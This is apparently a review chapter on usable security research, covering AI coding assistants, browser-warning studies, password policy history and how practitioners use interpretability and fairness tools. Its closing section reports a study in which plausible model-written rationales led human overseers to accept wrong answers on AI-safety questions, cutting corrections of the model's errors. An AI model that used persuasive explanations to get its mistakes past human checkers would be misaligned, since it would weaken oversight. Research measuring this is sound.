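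When a central team builds a protection for many apps, its mistakes affect all of them. The networking library that left certificate checks off by default endangered every app whose developer relied on that default. A central team can fix such an error once for everyone, but only if someone finds it.

### When an assistant writes the code

Programmers now often ask an AI coding assistant for code they would once have copied from a forum. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security, then watched 14 of them work with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The engineers chose whether to add a feature, start a project or fix a bug. Each task involved security, but the instructions didn't mention it.

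Only two of the 14 engineers caught a problem that the instructions hadn't mentioned. One was building a page for updating user profiles and noticed that the assistant's code accepted any user ID sent with the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, and it raised a kind of attack he hadn't considered. The paper reports in most places that nobody mentioned security in their first prompt, but in one place that 12 of the 14 didn't. By either count, most of the engineers left security out minutes after discussing it in an interview.

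Bappy and colleagues conclude that coding assistants lead developers to think about security when reviewing code rather than when writing it. The interviews make this plausible. One engineer said that he had become lazy and no longer read the code line by line. But the study had no comparison group working without an assistant, and the students in Naiakshina's study ignored security without one, so the assistants may not be the cause. Bappy and colleagues also found that experience didn't reliably predict who would catch a problem, but only two people caught one, too few to judge by.

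An experiment by Perry and colleagues, which Bappy's team cite, is better evidence that assistants can make security worse. Developers with an assistant wrote less secure code than those without, and were more likely to believe it was secure. Newer assistants may write safer code, so the effect may be smaller with them. Bappy's team also cite an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which security prompts and guidelines reduced developers' use of insecure suggestions. Some of the engineers in the 2026 study had invented similar precautions, such as reusable prompts with security instructions and limits on what the assistant could do. They had to remember to use these precautions because neither their tools nor their employers provided them.

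A framework can reject unsafe database commands whether a person or an assistant wrote them, and the assistant can use the error message to fix the command. The profile page is harder to protect because no general rule can determine who should be allowed to edit what. A framework could still refuse to publish a page until the programmer has stated who may use it, but someone would have to check that those permissions were right.

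## Measure the result: laboratory studies and deployed telemetry

After redesigning a warning or programming interface, a team must test whether people do better with the new version. It can watch volunteers use the new version in a laboratory, or release it and collect telemetry from ordinary use. Researchers have done both with browser certificate warnings, and the results seem to contradict each other.

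### Two sets of click-through rates

In *Crying Wolf*, Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009) asked 100 people in a laboratory to look up information on websites and showed them certificate warnings during the task. They measured the click-through rate, the share of warnings that people dismiss to continue.

| Browser in the laboratory | Bank's site | University library's site |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2 | 90% | 95% |
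| Firefox 3 | 55% | 60% |
| Internet Explorer 7 | 90% | 100% |

Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* used telemetry from people who had agreed to share usage data. Their browsers displayed 25.4 million dismissible warnings over about two months in 2013.

| Warning in ordinary use | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

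The laboratory figures suggest that certificate warnings protect few people, while the telemetry suggests that most browser warnings work well. But malware and phishing warnings are nearly always right, so people have more reason to heed them than to heed certificate warnings. Sunshine's team didn't test Chrome, and the telemetry didn't cover Internet Explorer. The only closely comparable results are for Firefox's certificate warning, which people dismissed 55–60% of the time in the laboratory and 33% in ordinary use.

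Mozilla had reworded that Firefox warning between the two studies. The new wording probably doesn't explain much of the gap, since changing the text alone made almost no difference when Google tested it in Chrome.

The laboratory setting is a more likely cause. Sotirakopoulos and colleagues, whose work Akhawe and Felt describe, repeated the experiment with a more representative group. On the bank's site, 80% of participants clicked through the warning in Firefox and 72% in Internet Explorer. Afterwards, 46% of participants said they had continued because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to complete the task. If all of them would have turned back at home, the click-through rate would fall to roughly 30%, close to the telemetry figure. But people who have just ignored a warning have a motive to blame the setting, so the match may be a coincidence.

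Volunteers for telemetry aren't typical either. Only about 1% of Firefox users had opted in, and Akhawe and Felt suspect that these volunteers dismiss warnings more readily than other users. If so, the true dismissal rate was even lower, and the gap with the laboratory results was wider.

### Why Chrome's rate was double Firefox's

Telemetry showed a 37-point difference between the two browsers' certificate warnings, but it couldn't show what caused it. Akhawe and Felt considered five explanations.

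One difference is that Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, and Chrome didn't. Suppose a user encounters two sites with faulty certificates, leaves the first, and visits the second nine times. Firefox warns her twice and she dismisses one warning, while Chrome warns her ten times and she dismisses nine. The same behavior produces a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome.

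Chrome also blocked users from bypassing certificate warnings on some important sites, including PayPal and Twitter. These warnings made up 20% of all certificate warnings in Chrome, and the researchers left them out of the click-through rate. Counting them all as heeded would lower Chrome's rate from 70% to about 56%.

The other explanations were the number of clicks, the warning's appearance and differences between the browsers' users. Firefox's certificate warning took three clicks to dismiss and Chrome's took one. But Chrome's phishing warning took two clicks and still had a higher click-through rate than Firefox's, which took one. Firefox's certificate warning also had a picture of a policeman. Different users probably account for only a few percentage points, because the browsers' click-through rates were much closer for malware and phishing warnings.

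To separate such causes, researchers need to assign people to different versions at random, as Felt's team later did with Chrome's certificate warning. Random assignment works with telemetry as well as in a laboratory, if the company is willing to run the experiment.

### Whose password is at risk?

Laboratory studies often give participants an invented account so that they don't risk their own money. This may reduce ecological validity, which is how closely behaviour in a study matches behaviour in real life.

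*The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007), which also reported the experiment with the missing sign-in pictures, tested this in the same experiment with 67 customers of one bank. One group played a doctor with a test account. A second group played the same role but was also told that the doctor wanted to protect his password. The third group used their own accounts. In the last task, a full-page certificate warning replaced the password-entry page.

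| Group | Entered the password despite the warning |
|---|---|
| Played a role | 10 of 18 |
| Played a role, with a reminder about security | 12 of 17 |
| Used their own account | 8 of 22 |

The researchers concluded that people behave less securely when they play a role. That may well be true, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The fairest comparison is between the own-account group and the role-playing group that, like it, got no reminder about security. Chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one between these groups about 18% of the time. The result was statistically significant only when the researchers compared the own-account group with the reminded group, or with both role-playing groups combined. The reminded group did worst, even though the reminder should have made people more careful.

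The team also excluded three people from the own-account group because they said they had entered their passwords but the software had no record of it. Counting them would make the result either 8 or 11 out of 25.

A laboratory study can be unrealistic even when participants use their real accounts. In *Commentary on new usable security research*, Patrick argued that the experiment overestimated how often people ignore these indicators in real life, because the researchers had neglected the psychology of taking part in research. A participant in a Harvard classroom might assume, correctly, that the university wouldn't let anyone steal her money. The researchers' ethical rules allowed them to make participants feel less secure than they were, but forbade exposing them to a real attack.

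Researchers can check the realism of password studies more directly if they have access to people's real passwords. Fahl (2013) compared the study behaviour of 645 participants with their real password choices, in online and laboratory studies, with and without drawing attention to security. Because this compares each person's behaviour with their own real choices, differences can't come from having recruited unusual people. In *Measuring Password Guessability for an Entire University*, Mazurek, Komanduri and colleagues (2013) avoided passwords invented for a study altogether by analysing the ones people used to sign in to their university's systems.

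Surveys are cheaper, but they are a poor guide to what people actually do. When Sunshine's team surveyed 409 people online about the same browsers' certificate warnings, fewer than half said they would continue, whereas most laboratory participants did continue. The laboratory setting probably raised that rate, so the difference doesn't prove that the survey was wrong.

In interviews by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, advanced users said they would not continue past a certificate warning on a bank's site, while novices said they would. But in Firefox telemetry, people testing the nightly versions, who are probably more technical than most, dismissed 43% of certificate warnings, compared with 32% for users of the more finished beta version. These results could both be true, because the interviews concerned only a bank's site and the telemetry covered every kind of site.

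### Four successes out of twelve

Laboratory studies are usually small. In the 1999 PGP test, 4 of 12 people (33%) sent correctly encrypted email, but a different dozen might have done better or worse. Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of studies. For 4 out of 12, the interval runs from about 10% to 65%.

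The ends of the range are true success rates that would make the observed result surprising. If only 10% of people could do the task, the chance of four or more successes among 12 would be about 2.5%, and if 65% could, the chance of four or fewer would also be about 2.5%.

The range is wide, but it is enough for some decisions. A company should not release PGP on the assumption that most people will manage to use it, because if 80% could, a result this poor would occur in only about one test in 1,700. The test can't rule out that a slight majority would succeed, but a company that needs nearly everyone to succeed can improve the software without settling that question.

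A dozen people is too few to compare two designs. Suppose 8 of another 12 people had succeeded with a new version of PGP, compared with 4 of the first 12. The observed success rate would have doubled, but two equally good designs would produce a gap at least this large about 22% of the time. Researchers would need about 35 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement from 33% to 67%, and about 140 in each group for an improvement from 33% to 50%.

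Small tests are better at discovering that a problem exists. If a mistake affects one person in five, a test with 12 people has a 93% chance of including at least one who makes it. For a mistake that affects one in 20, the chance is 46%. A laboratory test can therefore easily miss a rare mistake, even one that would harm thousands of people after release.

### What telemetry leaves out

Telemetry can detect small differences and rare events, but a huge sample doesn't correct a mistake in what the software counts. Akhawe and Felt at first found a click-through rate of 4.3% for Firefox's certificate warning. Their code had included warnings inside frames, which are sections of a page that load content separately, and users may never have noticed those. When they counted only warnings that filled the tab, the rate was 33.0%. The corrected figure comes from 10,976 warnings shown to people using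 pre-release versions, a tiny part of the 25.4 million warnings in the study.

Telemetry also records what people clicked but not why. A user who dismisses a certificate warning may not have understood it, or she may know that the site belongs to her employer and has always had a faulty certificate. Telemetry can't distinguish a mistake from a justified decision without data on whether an attack was under way, and in 2013 the researchers couldn't identify false alarms. Acer's team later traced the causes of many of Chrome's certificate errors, but finding that a clock was wrong doesn't show whether the user knew it.

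Researchers can sometimes infer people's reasons from other clicks. In Chrome, people dismissed 82% of warnings about certificates from an untrusted issuer, but only 57% of warnings about expired ones. Akhawe and Felt took this as evidence that some users paid attention to the message. The type of error made little difference in Firefox, so they rejected the alternative explanation that untrusted certificates appear on less important sites. But their Firefox figures for each error covered only people who had already chosen to add an exception for the site. Most of these people had probably decided to proceed by then, so the figures can't rule out that the site's importance affected that decision.

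Changes over time are hard to interpret too. The click-through rate for Chrome's malware warning varied from week to week between 11.2% and 24.9%, although the warning stayed the same. Akhawe and Felt think this was because Chrome blocked a whole page if any part of it came from a site on the malware list. When a malicious advertisement appeared on a well-known website, people who trusted the website may have dismissed the warning. If Google had redesigned the warning between a bad week and a good one, it could have wrongly credited the new design with halving the rate.

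Telemetry can't evaluate a protection that doesn't exist yet. Researchers have to build a prototype, which may introduce new problems. *Prototyping Usable Privacy and Security Systems* (Mathis, Vaniea and Khamis, 2021) describes a sign-in method that needed a phone with screens on both sides. Its inventors tested it by joining two phones together, and the extra weight of this prototype, rather than the method itself, made signing in less pleasant. The 12 experts whom Mathis and colleagues interviewed also pointed to the high cost of testing hardware outside the laboratory.

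Companies hold most telemetry and choose what to publish. Felt worked at Google, and Akhawe ran the Firefox measurements as an intern at Mozilla. They published Chrome's 70% click-through rate, so researchers inside companies do sometimes publish unflattering results. But outsiders often can't check the results companies release, such as Google's claim that automatic two-step verification halved account compromises.

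Researchers can collect their own data on a smaller scale. *Observing Passwords in Their Natural Habitat* describes the Security Behavior Observatory, which has monitored home Windows computers since 2014. By the time of that presentation, about 500 people had taken part and about 200 were still active. That is enough people to study everyday habits such as password reuse, but far too few to measure how people respond to a rare attack.

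### Ask people at the time

Researchers can learn why people dismiss a warning by asking them just after they do it. One way is experience sampling, in which participants answer short questions at certain moments in their ordinary lives. Akhawe and Felt suggested installing a browser extension that would record how someone responded to a real warning and then display a survey. The extension could also show questions about unrelated browser features, so that participants wouldn't realize the study was about security and become more careful.

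The timing of an interview matters because people soon forget a warning, if they read it at all. In a 2006 laboratory study by Dhamija and colleagues, 15 of 22 participants quickly clicked through a certificate warning without reading it. Only one participant could later tell the researchers what it had said. People interviewed a week after seeing a real warning would probably be guessing.

An immediate survey still depends on people knowing their own reasons and reporting them honestly. Someone who clicked without thinking may say she trusted the site, since that answer sounds more sensible. Researchers can compare her answer with the technical record, which might show she had never visited the site before. They should also survey people who turned back, because some may have abandoned a harmless site they needed.

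People who answer the survey may differ from those who close it. If 1,000 people dismiss a warning, 100 answer the survey, and 80 of those say they knew the site, only 8% of the whole group have given that reason. The 900 who didn't answer could have had different reasons. Researchers can at least compare the types of error that respondents and non-respondents saw, and how quickly each group clicked.

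### From a dozen volunteers to every user

Each method is cheaper or safer than the alternatives at some stage of a redesign. A team can start with a few volunteers and involve more people as its confidence grows, provided it decides in advance when to stop.

| Stage | What to do | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose | Watch a few people attempt the whole task with the existing version | When several sessions in a row reveal no new serious mistake |
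| Repair | Test the new version on people who haven't seen it, without telling them to think about security | When 30 people in a row make no irreversible mistake. After any such mistake, change the design and start the count again |
| Compare | Randomly assign people to the old or new version | At the number of people chosen beforehand, whatever the result looks like |
| Trial release | Give the new version to a random 1% of users and record both harms and inconvenience | At once if lockouts or abandoned tasks exceed a limit set beforehand, otherwise after a fixed number of weeks |
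| Ask why | Survey a sample of trial users just after they override or obey the protection | At the planned number of answers. If most overrides seem justified, reduce the false alarms before going further |
| Full release | Increase the share of users in steps, and leave a small random group on the old version | Pause at any step where harm rises. Move the last group over once the benefit is clear and has lasted |

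If thirty people complete a laboratory study without a serious mistake, the true rate of such mistakes could still be almost 10%. That result justifies a larger comparison, but not a release to millions of people. A trial release may reveal mistakes that affect one person in 10,000, which a laboratory study would almost certainly miss, so it should start with a version that the team can withdraw quickly. If a mistake could permanently lock people out of their accounts or expose their private keys, the team needs a working way to recover from it before the trial begins.

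The comparison needs a fixed size because a team that keeps checking its results is more likely to be fooled by chance. If two versions are equally good, one test at the usual 5% threshold will show a false difference 5% of the time. A team that checks at five evenly spaced points, and stops as soon as it sees a significant result, will be wrong about 14% of the time. Some statistical methods allow early checks by setting a stricter threshold. A trial release should use one so that the team can stop before the planned end date if the new version is causing harm.

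When some people stay on the old version, both groups face the same websites in the same week, so the weekly swings that affected Chrome's malware warning don't distort the comparison. But the people on the old version may be less protected, so that group should be no larger than the measurement requires. The team should also leave out anyone it knows to be at high risk, such as a dissident whose account is already under attack.

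## Get the findings into products and standards

A research team can show that a new design works better and still have no power to release it. Only the browser maker can ship a new warning, and only an employer or website can stop enforcing a bad password rule. Usable security researchers gained some influence over these decisions by building a profession and by joining the companies that made the products.

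### A conference, laboratories and public money

Lorrie Cranor founded the Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security (SOUPS), which first met in 2005. She worked at AT&T's research laboratory before directing the usable security laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. The speakers' biographies for a 2024 USENIX panel, *Reflecting on Twenty Years of Usable Privacy and Security*, include several moves between research, industry and government. Mary Ellen Zurko, who defined "user-centered security" in 1996, became the security architect of one of IBM's earliest clouds. Cranor spent 2016 as chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency. She also co-founded Wombat, a security training company that Proofpoint later bought. Proofpoint supplied the phishing training at UC San Diego Health. That training barely reduced clicks on phishing links, so commercial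 success is poor evidence that a protection works.

Public funding grew too. Landwehr, Reiter and colleagues (2022), in *Looking Backwards (and Forwards)*, recall that the US National Science Foundation's first cybersecurity program funded about 37 projects with just under $5 million. By 2022, its successor had more than 1,000 active awards worth almost $400 million. These totals cover all of computer security. But Apu Kapadia, who represented usable security on the panel transcribed in the paper, said the current program had embraced human-centered work since it began ten years earlier. He also said that computer scientists had to learn social science methods as they went, and that he was scared to reread some of his early articles.

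### What a team inside the company can do

Researchers outside a company can usually report a problem but not fix it themselves. Fahl's team warned app developers about false certificates, but three months later most of them still hadn't fixed the flaw. Acer's team worked at Google, so when it traced many of Android's certificate errors to a single cause, Google could remove that cause by changing Chrome. A team inside the company can also test warnings on randomly chosen users of the actual product and change a default for everyone, as Google's researchers did.

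A vendor can also remove its own mistakes. Gorski, Lo Iacono and Smith (2023) describe how Chrome added the word "Secure" to the address bar to make the padlock easier to understand. People could take the word to mean that the site was free of fraud, and Chrome later dropped it. An outsider could have published the same criticism, but only Google could remove the label from Chrome.

The disadvantage is that the employer chooses the questions and decides what to publish. *When User Needs Meet Power* (Parkin, 2025) points out that academics have the opposite problem. Their independence can leave them with less access and influence, particularly now that so much of the field studies closed commercial products.

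### Password rules, 2004 to 2017

No single company could fix password rules, because thousands of organizations set their own. Many of them followed NIST, the US standards agency, which published guidance on electronic sign-in in 2004. In *Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies*, Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues said that probably no other document had influenced password policies as much.

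The guidance estimated a password's strength in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs:

- 4 bits for the first character;
- 2 bits for each of the next seven;
- 1.5 bits for each character from the ninth to the twentieth, and 1 bit for each one after that;
- 6 extra bits if the site required capitals and non-letters (a composition rule);
- up to 6 extra bits if the site rejected common words and passwords.

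An eight-character password therefore scored 4 + 14 = 18 bits. A composition rule raised the score to 24 bits, which implied 64 times as many guesses. Four more characters would have added the same 6 bits, so even by NIST's arithmetic a site could have required longer passwords instead of symbols.

NIST knew the estimate was crude. It wrote that it had little data on the passwords people actually chose, because administrators were understandably reluctant to reveal them. It expected people to put the capital first and the punctuation last, and it warned that forcing people to use random-looking passwords would backfire because they would write them down. Organizations evidently adopted the rules more readily than the caveats. Changing passwords every 90 days became customary, although NIST's worked examples had people changing them every two years or every ten.

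Researchers got the missing data when a thief broke into RockYou, which made applications for social networks, and someone posted 32 million of its users' passwords online. In 2010, Weir's team built a guessing attack from part of the list and tested it on a different part. NIST's method calculated how many guesses a site could safely allow for each minimum password length. At the lower of two security levels, those guesses were supposed to break no more than one account in 1,024, or about 0.1%.

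| Minimum length | Guesses allowed per account | Accounts broken |
|---|---|---|
| 7 characters | 64 | 3.2% |
| 8 characters | 256 | 6.0% |
| 9 characters | 724 | 7.2% |
| 10 characters | 2,048 | 7.1% |

The attack broke 33 to 74 times as many accounts as the method predicted. Requiring longer passwords made the result worse, because the method overestimated how much strength each extra character added and therefore let the attacker guess more often.

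Composition rules worked less well than hoped because people followed them predictably. Weir and colleagues could break 11% of passwords that had at least seven characters and mixed digits with other characters just by adding "1" to the end of their guesses. Rejecting common passwords worked much better. In a simulation that banned the 50,000 most common ones, an attacker with 4,096 guesses instead of 64 broke only 0.85% of the seven-character group. However, real users whose favourite password is rejected may choose another weak one. The passwords also came from RockYou accounts, which were less valuable than work accounts, and people may choose better passwords for work.

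In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, published the same year, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter studied more than 7,700 accounts to see whether a forced password change would shut out an attacker who already had the old password. Often it would not, because people made small changes, for example from "tarheels#1" to "tarheels#2" or "tarheels#11". Schneier's *Frequent Password Changes Is a Bad Security Idea* reports that an algorithm built on these habits broke into 17% of accounts in fewer than five guesses.

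For the other 83% of accounts, a change did stop an attacker with so few guesses, so expiry had some value. But under a 90-day rule, someone who steals a password at a random time has an average of 45 days to use it before the owner has to change it, which is longer than most thieves need.

Six years later, this was still a minority view. Slashdot's *Frequent Password Changes Are the Enemy Of Security, FTC Technologist Says* (2016) reports that when Cranor argued against frequent changes, a chief information officer asked her for research to support such a contrarian position, and she supplied the 2010 study. *Revisiting Password Rules* (Zhang-Kennedy, Chiasson and van Oorschot, 2016) reviewed the evidence and questioned whether the standard rules protected accounts against real attacks.

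NIST reversed its position in 2017, advising that services "should not" impose composition rules. William Burr, listed first on the 2004 guidance, co-wrote the 2017 revision, and its title page credits three other people as "usability authors". The 2025 revision prohibits the rules by changing the wording to "shall not", as Rolling Thunder Security notes in its summary of the two versions. NIST's explanation in *Strength of Passwords* is close to what Weir's team had found. Analyses of stolen passwords showed that composition rules helped less than people had thought, and the burden on users was severe.

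### Eighteen years, then eight more

Adams and Sasse published their interviews in 1999. The official advice changed 18 years later and became a prohibition after 26 years. Counting from the 2010 studies, the delays were 7 and 15 years.

Much of the delay before 2010 seems to have come from a lack of decisive evidence. Adams and Sasse had shown that password rules were a burden and that people got around them. But their interviews couldn't show how many accounts an attacker would break into with or without the rules, so a security manager could accept all their findings and still think the rules were worth the burden.

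The years after 2010 are harder to excuse, and the most likely explanation is that the people who set the rules didn't bear the burden of them. Parkin observes that a website loses nothing when a user has to remember one more password, unless the trouble sends her to a competitor. He cites work by Florêncio and Herley in which commercial sites kept their password rules simple for that reason. Employers don't face that pressure, because their staff can't take their accounts elsewhere. A manager who relaxes a rule may also get the blame for the next breach, while nobody blames him for the time wasted if he keeps it.

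Even now, some organizations have responded to the advice against forced password changes by requiring them less often instead of abolishing them. Parkin complains more broadly that owners pick the parts of a recommendation that suit them. Researchers asked companies to redesign security tools to require less effort, or at least to fit training to particular employees' needs. Companies instead bought generic training, which was cheaper and gave the managers responsible something to show for their work.

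Parkin advises researchers to assume that usability comes second for whoever owns the system, and to state which parts of a proposal the owner can't drop without losing the protection. For example, if a study supports allowing ten password attempts instead of three, the researchers might accept five but no fewer. They should also hold a "premortem", in which they imagine that the owner has already refused and work out why. If the owner won't accept any change, someone may be able to build a tool that doesn't need the owner's cooperation, as the makers of password managers did. The advice is sensible, but Parkin illustrates it with cases whose outcomes he already knew, so we can't tell whether a premortem would have helped in any of them.

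### Why software teams don't use the research

Most software comes from companies without a Chrome-sized security team. Gutfleisch, Acar and colleagues, in *How Does Usable Security (Not) End Up in Software Products?*, interviewed 25 people involved in developing software, for about 90 minutes each. The companies fell into four groups:

| | Few or no user-centered methods | Some user-centered methods |
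|---|---|---|
| **Unaware of usable security** | Rarely had design experts, or hardly involved them | Worked on usability, sometimes at the expense of security |
| **Aware of usable security** | Had security experts but did no usability testing | Had experts in the relevant subjects, and someone who kept them talking |

The five companies in the bottom-left group had a strong focus on security and dedicated security staff, but only one had a designer actively involved. An interviewee at one company said it had spent a very long time trying to hire a designer who also knew about security, and had concluded that "you have to make one yourself."

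Management priorities came up most often. Ten interviewees mentioned a lack of time, eight a lack of budget, and eight an attitude of "functionality first". One explained that customers had money for the main functions but not for security or usability. These figures count how many interviewees raised each problem, so they don't show which problem does the most damage.

Responsibility for usable security was also unclear. Different people made decisions that affected it at different stages of a project, and designers and security experts sometimes didn't talk to each other. One interviewee blamed sign-in problems on users' poor technical skills and said the team couldn't do anything about them. Adams and Sasse had criticized this attitude in 1999. Gutfleisch and colleagues recommend addressing usability earlier in development. One team they interviewed had done so by inviting designers to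 the meetings where it worked out how attackers might strike.

They also call for lighter methods, since few teams can run user studies. Gorski's team offer eight short principles for developers on teams that can't. One is that a decision too hard for the experts to automate is probably too hard for many users. The principles are easy to remember, but Gorski's team only give examples of them and don't test whether developers who read them build anything better.

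### Why prototypes stay in the laboratory

Research ideas can also stall before any company sees them. Mathis and colleagues interviewed twelve researchers who had built and tested new security or privacy systems. Besides the cost of realistic trials, the researchers described a shortage of open-source material to build on, resistance to unfamiliar designs, and too few places to publish a new system along with its evaluation. Kapadia similarly complains that reviewers reject useful papers for not being technically novel enough, so an academic who spends two years making an existing prototype reliable may have nothing to publish.

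Some research ideas reach products anyway. Mathis's team says several research systems that let users draw or click a password inspired Android's lock pattern. Google could do the engineering itself instead of waiting for a finished product.

### Did the research change practice?

Security practice may have changed because researchers found out what was wrong, or because a few platform owners acted for their own reasons and hired researchers to help. If evidence drives change, the best-studied problems should improve most, and organizations should adopt recommendations whole. If platform owners drive it, change should come where one company controls the product and gains from the improvement, and owners should adopt only the parts they like.

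Encrypted communication is a good test of whether adoption depends on a product's owner, and the evidence suggests that it does. Researchers have studied email encryption since the 1990s, but no single owner controls email. Gutfleisch's team cite a study of 27 years of email at one university, which found that people had encrypted 0.06% of 81 million messages. WhatsApp's single owner could turn on encryption for everyone. The partial retreat from password expiry also fits this explanation.

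Research evidence does more to explain the content of the changes. NIST based its explanation for dropping composition rules on research into stolen passwords, and it had no product to sell. Google had its own reasons for wanting a better certificate warning, but experiments determined which one users saw. The most plausible reading is that owners mostly decide whether and when to act, while research has more influence on what they do. A costly change that a company made soon after a study and against its own commercial interest would be evidence against this reading, but none of the cases here is clearly an example.

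Forced password changes may offer another way to test whether evidence or owners' incentives matter more. If evidence matters more, organizations of every kind should drop the rule at about the same rate. If incentives matter more, it should last longest where users can't leave. Forced changes were especially common at universities and government agencies, which fits the incentives explanation. Universities are the fairer comparison, though, because federal agencies also had NIST's guidance to follow.

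## How practitioners use interpretability and fairness toolkits

Engineers who build AI models already have free tools for checking them. Interpretability tools help people see how a model arrives at its outputs, and fairness toolkits measure whether it treats some groups worse than others. Researchers have watched practitioners use both, much as others watched people try to encrypt email. Most of these studies date from 2018 to 2022 and involve models that make simple predictions from a table of data. They are not a guide to current systems, but they show what technically trained people did with freely available tools.

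### A chart and a table

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants from 0 to 100. The average applicant gets 70, but Maria gets 47. A feature-attribution chart divides this 23-point difference among the facts about her that the model used. It would show bars of −18 for her debts and −5 for her income.

SHAP, a popular free package, calculates the bars with a method from game theory. In principle, it adds the facts in every possible order and averages the effect of each. If it adds Maria's debts first, they lower the score by 20 points, and her income then lowers it by another 3. If it adds her income first, that lowers the score by 7 points, and her debts then lower it by another 16. The averages are 18 points for her debts and 5 for her income. The bars describe only the model's arithmetic, not whether debts make people default or whether the model is right about Maria.

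A fairness toolkit compares the results for whole groups of applicants. (The figures in both examples are invented.)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 600 (60%) | 600 (60%) |
| Would repay a loan | 600 | 800 |
| Would repay, but refused | 60 (10%) | 240 (30%) |

The bank approves both groups at the same rate, but it refuses reliable applicants from group B three times as often as those from the other group. The model can therefore look fair or unfair, depending on which row someone compares. Toolkits offer many such measures, along with algorithms for narrowing the gaps. IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) has more than 70 measures, according to *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022).

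### Data scientists who trusted the charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether interpretability charts help data scientists find faults. They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work, then built those problems into a task using 1994 US census data and a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Eleven people each explored the data and the model with one of two tools and answered questions about what they saw. Five used SHAP, and six used charts of a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate contribution from each input, so it is simple enough to draw directly.

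| Problem | People who noticed |
|---|---|
| A model trained on 1994 data may not suit the present | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty wrongly classified cases are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| For a tenth of the high earners, the age was replaced with 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| Education appeared twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
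| Federal employees were split among three labels with the same meaning | 1 of 11 |

Most people noticed one problem, but the researchers had nearly given it away by asking whether the model would work well on current data. No more than four people noticed any of the faults planted in the data, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Yet participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One saw the spike at age 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Others trusted their tool because it was public and popular.

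The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with the labels rearranged, so that the least important facts appeared to matter most. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others, but did not differ significantly in how reasonable they found the explanations, how often they voiced suspicion, or how ready they thought the model was for release. About two-thirds of all participants leaned towards releasing it.

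Few survey respondents understood the charts, although all had access to a tutorial. When asked what the score axis on each chart represented, between 2% and 6% described it accurately and about half didn't understand it at all. GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users and found the task less demanding. People with more machine learning experience also read the charts better and were less willing to release the model.

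The answers about release are weak evidence of what participants would do at work, because approving an imaginary model harms nobody. Participants, who answered for a $20 gift card, may also have written less about the axes than they knew. Their misplaced confidence is harder to dismiss, since it also appeared in the hands-on sessions.

A smaller study, *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), had a more encouraging result. Most of its ten practitioners successfully used a different tool to answer questions about a model, though they struggled with background concepts such as how common each outcome was to begin with. The two findings are compatible because answering a question is easier than noticing a problem that nobody has mentioned.

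### Seeing inside the model

Charts like SHAP's explain a complex model after the fact. A more direct approach is to use a model simple enough to read in full. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether this helps people use a model well. In four experiments, 3,800 online workers estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula along with its predictions, and others saw only the predictions, which were the same for both groups on nearly every apartment.

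The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom. This worked well enough for ordinary apartments, but for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, it added $700,000 for two bathrooms that few buyers would need.

People who saw a short formula predicted the model's output better. However, they followed its advice on ordinary apartments no more closely than people whose model used a longer, hidden formula, even though following it would have made their estimates more accurate. In three of the four experiments, people who saw a formula corrected the model's overestimate for the three-bathroom apartment less than people who didn't see one.

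The exception was the third experiment, in which people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. In the fourth, some participants saw a message pointing out the apartment's unusual combination of rooms, and among them seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. The researchers think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. That fits the results, but such a message is harder to provide outside an experiment, because someone must first detect which cases are unusual.

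The researchers found the bathroom flaw by reading the model's formula, and used it to design their test. A clear model can therefore help an expert find faults, even if it distracts a layperson who is trying to price an apartment, so these results don't mean that developers should hide how a model works. The experiments covered only laypeople and one type of model, so they don't show how much experts benefit.

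### Explanations from language models

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which avoids the problem of unlabelled axes. But people may still accept a wrong answer because its explanation is plausible. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 safety-related questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. In one condition, people saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, in random order and each with a short rationale.

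The human answer to each question was the most common answer among three people. People got 62.5% of the questions right without help and 61.7% with it. Accuracy barely changed overall because two larger changes nearly cancelled out. With help, human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions Sonnet got wrong by itself, and rose by 7.3 percentage points on questions it got right. Per 1,000 questions, that is about 56 fewer correct answers in the first group and about 48 more in the second.

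For oversight, the lost corrections matter more, because people check a model to catch its mistakes. The study did not isolate the effect of the help, so other differences between conditions may have contributed. A second method, in which Google's Gemini split each question into smaller ones, raised overall accuracy to 64.5% but also reduced corrections of Gemini's errors.

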